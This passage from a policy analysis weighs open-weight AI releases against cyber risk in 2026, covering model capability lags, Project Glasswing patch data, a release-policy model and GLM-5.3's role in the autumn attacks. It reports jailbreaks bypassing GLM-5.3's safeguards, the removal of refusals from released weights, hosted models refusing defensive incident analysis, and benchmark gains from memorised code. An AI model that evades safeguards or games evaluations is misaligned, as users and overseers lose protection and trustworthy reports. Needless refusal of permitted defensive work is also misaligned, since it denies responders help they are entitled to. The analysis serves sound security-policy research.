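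Open weights also reach defenders whom closed schemes leave out. Independent researchers and most small companies had no access to Mythos Preview. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests using open-weight models to sort reports, draft patches, write tests and examine private code that a company can't send to an outside provider. This saves less money than it seems to, because the company has to pay for computers and engineers, and a cheaper model may produce more false leads for the engineers to check. Defenders can also use open-weight models for tasks that commercial models refuse. According to Commey, Hugging Face reported that commercial models had refused to analyse files from a live attack, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

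These benefits come from defenders having the model and don't depend on criminals misusing it first. They are largest when defenders have it before attackers do. Large companies can often search their code for flaws with a closed model months before an open-weight model matches it. Smaller organisations that rely on open weights start at the same time as the attackers.

### What carries over in each domain

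In cybersecurity, most of the evidence on disclosure applies to the software flaws an AI model finds, but not to the release of the model itself. Vendors still respond to deadlines, fixes still give attackers clues, and users still install fixes late. Publishing a model's weights involves no step like a private report to the vendor, unless defenders get the model first. Metasploit and EternalBlue are closer comparisons for the release, and both suggest that attackers can act before many defenders have protected their systems.

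The evidence from software applies partly to fraud. Banks and telephone companies can act centrally, much as a software vendor does, and the studies of vendors give some reason to think that public pressure would make them act faster. But their measures make fraud harder without removing the weakness, and fraudsters can change the story they tell victims, so studies of how fast vendors write patches are no guide to how long these measures will work.

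Very little of the software comparison applies to sexual images made without consent, because there is no flaw to patch that would prevent the harm. Platforms can only limit the spread of the images and the specialised models.

The software comparison fits biology worst. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine after decades of research. If defenders can't develop a treatment or vaccine within a reasonable time, publication gives attackers knowledge that defenders can't use to protect people.

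## Whether defenders get enough time

Premise 5 of the case for early exposure is that society finishes its defences before stronger models spread. That depends on how long defenders have between learning of a danger and facing it, and on how long they need to prepare. For hacking, researchers have measured parts of both periods.

### The adaptation buffer

The cost of training the most capable AI model keeps rising, but once one developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner, who works on AI policy, points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task may need a world-class computing cluster at first and run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep a particular AI ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from terrorists permanently would have to control more computers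 every year. Toner thinks such a regime would fail and would also take away a good deal of people's freedom.

Toner proposes using the delay, or adaptation buffer, to prepare defences. During this time, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, so governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure and plan how to recover from large attacks, while companies build the best available models into defensive software. The buffer can be lengthened if developers hold back wide release for a while, which Toner supports, or if testers recognise sooner that a dangerous ability is coming.

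In Toner's account, defenders prepare in the period before open-weight models catch up, which counts against releasing weights early to expose misuse. Suppose people learn in January that a closed model can break into company networks, and an open-weight model matches it in July. Defenders who act on the January result have six months to prepare. If the developer had released the model's weights in January, defenders would have had the same information but no time to prepare.

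A supporter of early exposure could reply that a laboratory's test results will not persuade a hospital to replace its computers, so the six months would go unused. The buffer is indeed only a chance to prepare. Toner herself warns that it may be too short, that critical infrastructure may be very hard to overhaul, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

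### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. In one, AISI gave models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded non-specialist could usually do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten or more years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

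AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. One requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results show how the models compare with each other, but not how they would fare against a well-protected company. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

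The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

AISI cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. By November, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published the weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the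 lag between closed and open-weight models had "broadly held".

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing body CAISI, agrees with AISI's results on the shorter hacking tasks. It puts the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months on its general index of AI capability in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months when the test questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private.

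| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | about 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Leading open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
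| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

The choice of test questions explains some of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so public scores may overstate the ability of models that are behind. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

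The gap between open models and the frontier also varies by subject, but not always in the same direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's two figures suggest that the models it tested were further behind in hacking than in general ability.

Estimates of how much time defenders get can differ by months depending on when the count starts. Raschka compares open-weight models with closed models that the public can use, which starts the count at public release. But defenders learned what Mythos-class models could do on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two months before it released Mythos 5. Counting from the announcement, defenders had almost seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

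### What defenders did with a head start

With that announcement, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before others. The project gives some idea of how much defenders can do with such a head start. Anthropic also offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release these models without safeguards.

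Participants found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these. Anthropic did not say how many the participants had fixed in total, but some fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

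There are better figures on repairs to open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. It reports the flaws to each project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, and outside security firms check some of the findings first. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives running totals. The May figures below come from a message on the security site Openwall (2026) that quoted the dashboard at the time.

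| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers released about 23 patches a week.

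Recent reports explain only part of the backlog. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, but even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release quietly, and some of the unchecked reports will be false alarms.

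The delay comes mainly from having too few people to handle the reports, not from the difficulty of any one repair. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used a different Anthropic product on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their not having to go through volunteers. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about 6,400 of the almost 38,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged.

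Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) tried to check the details for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 421 on its dashboard, though the company had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51%. Developers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them.

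Garrity's figures suggest that the unpatched flaws are less dangerous on average than Anthropic's early announcements implied. By the same reasoning, defenders gained less from the window than the number of flaws found would suggest.

Attackers can still exploit a patched flaw on systems that haven't installed the patch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

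By early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Lambert (2026) noted in late October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, that people who respond to cyberattacks were already under strain. Large companies that control their own code probably got much further. But almost seven months was not enough for open-source software, and publishing a comparable model in April would have left maintainers less time. An earlier wave of attacks might have brought them more money or staff, but they already knew about the danger and lacked the time to deal with it.

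### Whom a restriction delays

Holding a model back gains time only against attackers who have no other way to get a similar one. On a benchmark of building exploits for the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, CAISI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a score of 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already ended the debate over restricting Mythos. But attackers do not have to wait for an open-weight release if they can get a similar model another way, for example by training their own on a hosted model's answers.

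Commey built a mathematical model of release policy around this difference. It includes skilled attackers who can look for substitutes, opportunists who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations. If skilled attackers obtain substitutes faster than defenders do, they will have the capability under a restriction before the defenders it shuts out.

Each group in the model finds a substitute at a constant average rate. In Commey's baseline, this takes skilled attackers a little over a year on average and defenders about 17 months. After one year of restriction, a skilled attacker has about a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender about 50%. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both figures to 100%, a gain of about 39 percentage points for skilled attackers and 50 for defenders. It would also have given the capability to nearly all the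 opportunists, who rarely have substitutes.

The comparison reverses if, for example, skilled attackers need an average of five years to find a substitute for the model and defenders need eight months. Publication then gives attackers 3.7 times as much added capability as defenders over the first year. Attackers may gain more even when they find substitutes faster than defenders do, if they can do more with the model.

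### The chance that a window works

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. Commey gives the chance of success as

*P* = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)).

Here *m* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and *t* is the length of the window. Rates are per year, so a rate of 4 means an average wait of three months. The fraction *m* / (*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

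In one of Commey's cases, defenders take two years on average (*m* = 0.5 per year), attackers take three months (*s* = 4 per year), and the window lasts a year. The chance that defenders finish first within the window is (0.5 / 4.5) × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.11. A longer window would hardly help, because at these rates the chance can never exceed one in nine.

A second case is closer to recent experience. Suppose defenders take just under five months on average (*m* = 2.5, Commey's baseline), attackers take five and a half months (*s* = 2.2), and the window lasts six months. A defender's chance of being protected in time is then 2.5 / 4.7 × (1 − e^(−2.35)), or about 0.48. A developer that gave the model to many such defenders could expect about half of them to be protected in time.

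The table shows what happens when one input in this second case changes.

| Change to the second case | *m* | *s* | *t* | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Window twice as long | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Attackers half as fast | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Defenders twice as fast | 5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Defenders as slow as open-source patching | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

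Doubling the defenders' speed helps far more than doubling the length of the window, so Commey recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date.

The last row is a rough estimate from the Glasswing dashboard. At most 39% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had a known patch by 2 November. A constant rate of about 1.1 a year would produce 39% in that time. Correcting for false alarms or missed patches would raise this rate, and including the time users take to install a patch would lower it.

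The value of *s* in the second case comes from treating the open-weight lag as the time attackers need to find a substitute, which Commey warns against. A well-funded attacker may steal a model long before anyone publishes one like it, while an attacker without expensive hardware may be unable to run a large open-weight model for months after its release. Nobody has measured how long either kind of attacker takes.

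The formula also makes attackers equally likely to obtain a substitute in any week, including the first. Open-weight models have instead followed closed ones with a fairly regular lag. A predictable lag helps defenders more than an unpredictable one with the same average. In the second case, the defenders' chance would rise from 0.48 to about 0.68 if the substitute were certain to arrive at exactly five and a half months.

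### Which release policy comes out best

Commey also compares four complete policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. Some of the benefits, such as privacy and competition, have little to do with security. The harms include a one-time penalty for open weights because nobody can recall them. Commey ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs to see how much the result depends on the assumptions.

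| Policy | When it does best | Share of combinations in which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access only | Opportunists do severe harm and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | Opportunists do fairly serious harm, but wide access helps defenders a lot | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Opportunists do moderate harm | 44% |
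| Open weights with minimal safeguards | Opportunists do very little harm | 7% |

Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, restricted access ranks first 32% of the time, almost as often as open weights with safeguards. With narrower ranges, it ranks first 8% of the time. The assumed benefits of openness affect the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

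At Commey's baseline values, the defender-first window does slightly better than open weights with safeguards. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed. Commey says this figure should not be read as a recommendation. Given the measured lags, a window that long would probably outlast the developer's lead by a year or more.

The strong result for open weights with safeguards depends on how well the safeguards work once a model is public. Commey assumes that skilled attackers remove them but that they still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse in the baseline case. That figure may be too high, since an opportunist can download a model whose refusals someone else has already weakened. If safeguards deter few people, the case for publishing is weaker wherever opportunists can do serious harm.

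The model cannot settle the argument over early exposure because it leaves out learning from observed misuse. It covers a single release, and defenders deploy at the same rate whatever they have seen, whereas the argument concerns what people learn from one release before the next. An advocate could represent that benefit as a higher *m* for the next release. The table suggests that such an increase could be valuable, but the argument would still need evidence that seeing misuse makes defenders faster, and by enough to outweigh the harm from the earlier release.

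### When restrictions hinder defenders

Restrictions can also slow the people they are meant to protect, as they did when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. According to Commey, the staff had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused to process them because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

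Running GLM-5.2 in-house let the staff finish the analysis and kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive material in the records away from outside companies. Z.ai had released the model about a month earlier.

This incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can block defensive work at a bad moment, but it is only one case. Nobody has reported how often hosted models refuse such work, how much the refusals delayed Hugging Face, or whether another model would have done as well as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face advised that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready to run in-house for work that hosted models reject.

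GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it would handle attack code, but that also helps attackers. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop exploits across ten software tasks.

Since defenders and attackers may submit the same code, a provider may do better to check who is asking. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified incident responders, with detailed logs and a later review, or a private copy of an unpublished model that organisations such as hospitals and power companies could run themselves. In October, Anthropic expanded its verification programme partly along these lines, with three levels of access for security professionals and fewer blocked requests. Such schemes help in an emergency only if responders have passed the checks before the attack begins.

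## The release of GLM-5.3 and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's staff used to investigate the break-in at their company. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than its predecessor, and it was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Within weeks of its release, AI-assisted attacks were rising. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of the case for early exposure, but the test is messy because several other things changed in the same months.

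### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe". Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, later collected stronger warnings from others. On 9 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers new exploits for essentially all software and that "it would be chaos". The next day the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

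Two other forecasts were easier to check. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, said defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to find and use flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police. On 28 April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made the more modest prediction that attackers would make more use of known flaws that many organisations had not patched.

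### Z.ai's release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use it.

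The company also opened a website listing the vulnerabilities its models had found. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. It lists 1,097 as medium to high severity, but Axios describes a similar number as high or critical, so it is unclear how many were serious. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that several Chinese universities and security companies took part in the testing (Zhipu is Z.ai's name in China). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

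Z.ai presented all this as help for defenders, saying they needed an "open shield". It did not argue that criminals' abuse of the model would reveal anything useful, and it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

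A two-week window gives each defender about a 9% chance of being protected before it closes, according to Commey's formula with the values used earlier, in which defenders take just under five months on average. Large companies had longer in practice, because Project Glasswing began in April.

### What testers found

The US testing body CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic followed on 29 September. The security company Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute reported their own results at the end of October. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the American figures.

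| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | Z.ai | 54.4% | Less than half as much for GLM-5.2 |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best American model: 44.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
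| Taking full control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
| Attacks with many dependent steps | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | Its best result for an open-weight model |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. CAISI reported 61% and Anthropic 12% because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only attempts that produced a complete exploit.

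The two assessments also describe the model's capability differently, but their findings are consistent. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, while Anthropic found it almost level with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was itself four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and American companies had released better models by then.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model much as an attacker might. One of them had it work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Both sessions took place in isolated test environments.

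Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed Z.ai's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulations, and that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Part of that difference comes from the form of release, since customers of a hosted service cannot alter the model. Z.ai may well have improved GLM-5.3's refusals during its two-week delay, but it could not stop users from removing them after release.

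Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it used its assessment to ask governments to test the model's successors. But its scores are consistent with those of CAISI, which has no product to sell. Anthropic's commercial interest calls for more caution about its broader judgement that GLM-5.3 "significantly" increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, because that judgement depends on what attackers could already get, which Anthropic's tests did not measure.

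The other two assessments broadly agree. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. In the three it completed, it moved from one compromised application to other machines on a simulated network, and wrote and repaired its own tools.

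Irregular also found a reason to doubt models' scores for finding vulnerabilities. When Irregular hid vulnerabilities in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had often been trained on the original code and could compare the two versions. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This may inflate results on tests such as CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5, although Irregular had seen closed models do the same. It matters less for building exploits, where success depends on whether the attack works.

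### The autumn attacks

Officials saw little change in the first few weeks after Z.ai published the weights. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months. Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had released patches at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

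Martin was reporting a blog post by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who expected the rise. Chismon argued that attackers can hand more of their work to AI because they can easily tell whether it has succeeded. An exploit either works or fails, so an automated system can keep trying until it works. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch or a mistaken firewall rule can shut down the business they are protecting, so a person has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. Chismon thought that automated defence would take time and research to become reliable, and told organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means until then.

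In October, software companies and researchers disclosed many critical vulnerabilities within a short time, including some in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. People began to call the month "Black October". Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of the month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The European Commission also suffered a break-in that month.

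On 3 November, however, British officials still described the danger as mostly in the future. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had seen a surge in vulnerabilities found but no corresponding rise in exploitation.

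Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, intended for testing an organisation's own defences, let an AI model plan and carry out an attack by running hacking tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

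Artex, the framework attracting most attention, was reportedly used in the European Commission break-in, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. On 5 December the FBI warned more broadly that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026).

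### Why the official statements seem to conflict

On a quick reading, the NCSC's two November statements seem to contradict each other. If attacks had been rising since September, experts should presumably have noticed by 3 November.

The statements differ partly because they are about different things. The earlier one compares exploitation with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. The later one is about attacks that used AI, and the NCSC stressed that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. Attackers could therefore have been using AI much more against old weaknesses without exploiting many of the flaws that defenders were discovering. The number of AI-assisted attacks can also rise faster than the total if people who used to attack by hand start using a framework.

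Delay probably explains some of the rest, because victims take time to discover a break-in and investigators take longer to work out that an AI system carried it out. An annual report published in early November would have drawn mostly on incidents from earlier months. By the end of November, the NCSC could recognise a trend that had begun in September.

The Japanese figures show a steep rise in the first half of October, which is harder to reconcile with the statement of 3 November. They count reported breaches in one country, whereas British officials were describing exploitation more generally. One attack on a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to report a breach, so the number of separate attacks may have grown less than eightfold.

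The NCSC's views on who benefits from AI differ mainly in timescale. Chismon expected attackers to gain more in the short term. The annual report predicted that the "structural advantage" would stay with defenders, because they own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them, but said they would need investment and clear direction to use it.

### How much of the rise came from GLM-5.3?

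The timing fits, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August and the rise in attacks began in September. The NCSC also specifically mentioned open models as a category, and GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model for hacking until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

The methods fit less well, because GLM-5.3's main advance was in building exploits, while the attackers in the NCSC's cases relied on familiar weaknesses and standard security tools that "provide no new capability". An attacker looking for a forgotten password or an unprotected API may not need GLM-5.3, since GLM-5.2 had been available since June and DeepSeek's models were cheaper. Some attackers had started before GLM-5.3's weights were public. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack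 on Taiwan's government.

Resold access to hosted models is a plausible alternative explanation, because it gives attackers a capable model without an open release. The NCSC mentioned both resold access and open models but did not say which was more common.

Artex and similar frameworks need a model to direct them, and a model can do much more in an attack when a framework connects it to tools. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert argued after the Mythos announcement that people who download a model's weights still lack the computing power and tools needed to match its real-world performance. Frameworks now supply many of those tools. If a break-in required both Artex and the model, asking which one caused it may have no useful answer.

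Defenders' own work may also have contributed, because they released a record number of patches, and each patch gives clues about how to attack systems that haven't installed it. Horne's agency found that even state-linked hackers often exploited vulnerabilities that already had a patch. But Black October was mainly a surge in vulnerability disclosures, which could have happened without any increase in attacks. Much of the surge may reflect defenders using AI to search old code, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing and Z.ai's scanning service.

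Even a precise count of the attacks that used GLM-5.3 would not be enough to work out how many the release added. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators examine 200 AI-assisted break-ins and find that 60 used GLM-5.3. If 40 of those 60 attackers would have succeeded anyway with GLM-5.2 or resold access to a hosted model, the release added 20 break-ins. GLM-5.3 was used in 30% of the attacks, but its release increased the total by only 11%, from 180 to 200. If hardly any of the 60 had a good substitute, the release increased the total by more than 40%.

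On present evidence, open-weight models as a group probably contributed to the rise in attacks. Nobody has shown how much GLM-5.3 contributed, or how many of the attackers could have carried out their attacks without it.

Better data could settle much of this. Frameworks have to store the address or name of the model they use, so files from seized or abandoned attack servers could show which models attackers chose. Many people run open-weight models through hosting companies, whose records could show whether suspicious use of GLM-5.3 grew in September. Closed-model providers could publish how much abuse they trace to stolen keys and resellers each month, using the same definitions. If that abuse fell as open-weight attacks rose, attackers had probably switched from closed to open-weight models.

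Agencies could also publish incidents by when the attack began instead of when the victim reported it, and record whether the attackers used an old weakness, a recently patched flaw or an unknown one. Researchers could then look for changes after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, each new version of Artex, and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. A jump in the use of unknown flaws would suggest that stronger models were the cause, while a jump in attacks on exposed passwords after a new version of Artex would suggest that the framework was.

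### Was the misuse seen early, and was it small?

If the rise did begin in September, the public learned of it within three months of the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That is a fairly good result for supporters of early exposure, and faster than critics might have expected for models that people can run in private. In the earlier worked example, an early open release did less harm than a late hosted one if somebody noticed the misuse within about nine months.

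Stamos's prediction that attackers would leave no traces has so far been too pessimistic about attacks that use agentic frameworks. These frameworks try many things quickly, which makes them noisy and easy to detect, so defenders did not need a provider's logs to notice them. The NCSC warned that this may change if future frameworks are designed to be stealthy. Its cases would also leave out any attackers who are already quiet, so nobody knows whether the noisy ones are typical. Investigators can recognise a framework, but they cannot tell from that who is using it or which model it runs on.

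The harm from each known attack seems to have been moderate. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold in a network for later use. The harm from a foothold is hard to judge until someone uses it. In its annual report, the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028, so it did not think the worst outcomes had happened yet. The FBI's December warning shows that attackers were already trying to get into such systems, but these attempts do not show that any were shut down.

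If the Japanese reports reflect a real increase in attacks of close to eightfold, many moderate incidents could add up to a great deal of harm. Lambert also mentions the suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance at the end of October, though he doubts that it is strong evidence about AI, because the industry has a long history of hacks.

Earlier security tests had also revealed some of what the attacks showed. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during such tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Those incidents showed that AI agents would exploit neglected weaknesses, without any criminal having to download a model. The autumn attacks added the more persuasive evidence that criminals were widely using agents in this way. They provide less evidence about what happens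 when attackers use models like GLM-5.3 to find and exploit unknown flaws on a large scale.

### Did defenders act, and did patching keep up?

Defenders did a lot in 2026, but most of that work began before the autumn attacks. Patching surged after closed models found vulnerabilities and after the official warnings of June. Britain first announced Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents for defence, in July. A government pilot using frontier AI to examine official systems had already found hundreds of possible problems, some critical, by the time the NCSC published its annual report.

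The NCSC issued its guidance of 24 November in direct response to misuse. A week later it advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It gave this second set of advice because two AI models had solved, in a laboratory, the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The agency seems able to issue advice quickly in response to either kind of evidence, but it is unclear how many organisations will follow it.

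Software makers kept up with repairs better than their customers did. Horne said that some large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in October. Those figures show that AI can speed up repairs as well as attacks. But customers still had to install the patches to be protected, and the figures don't show what share of the dangerous flaws had been fixed.

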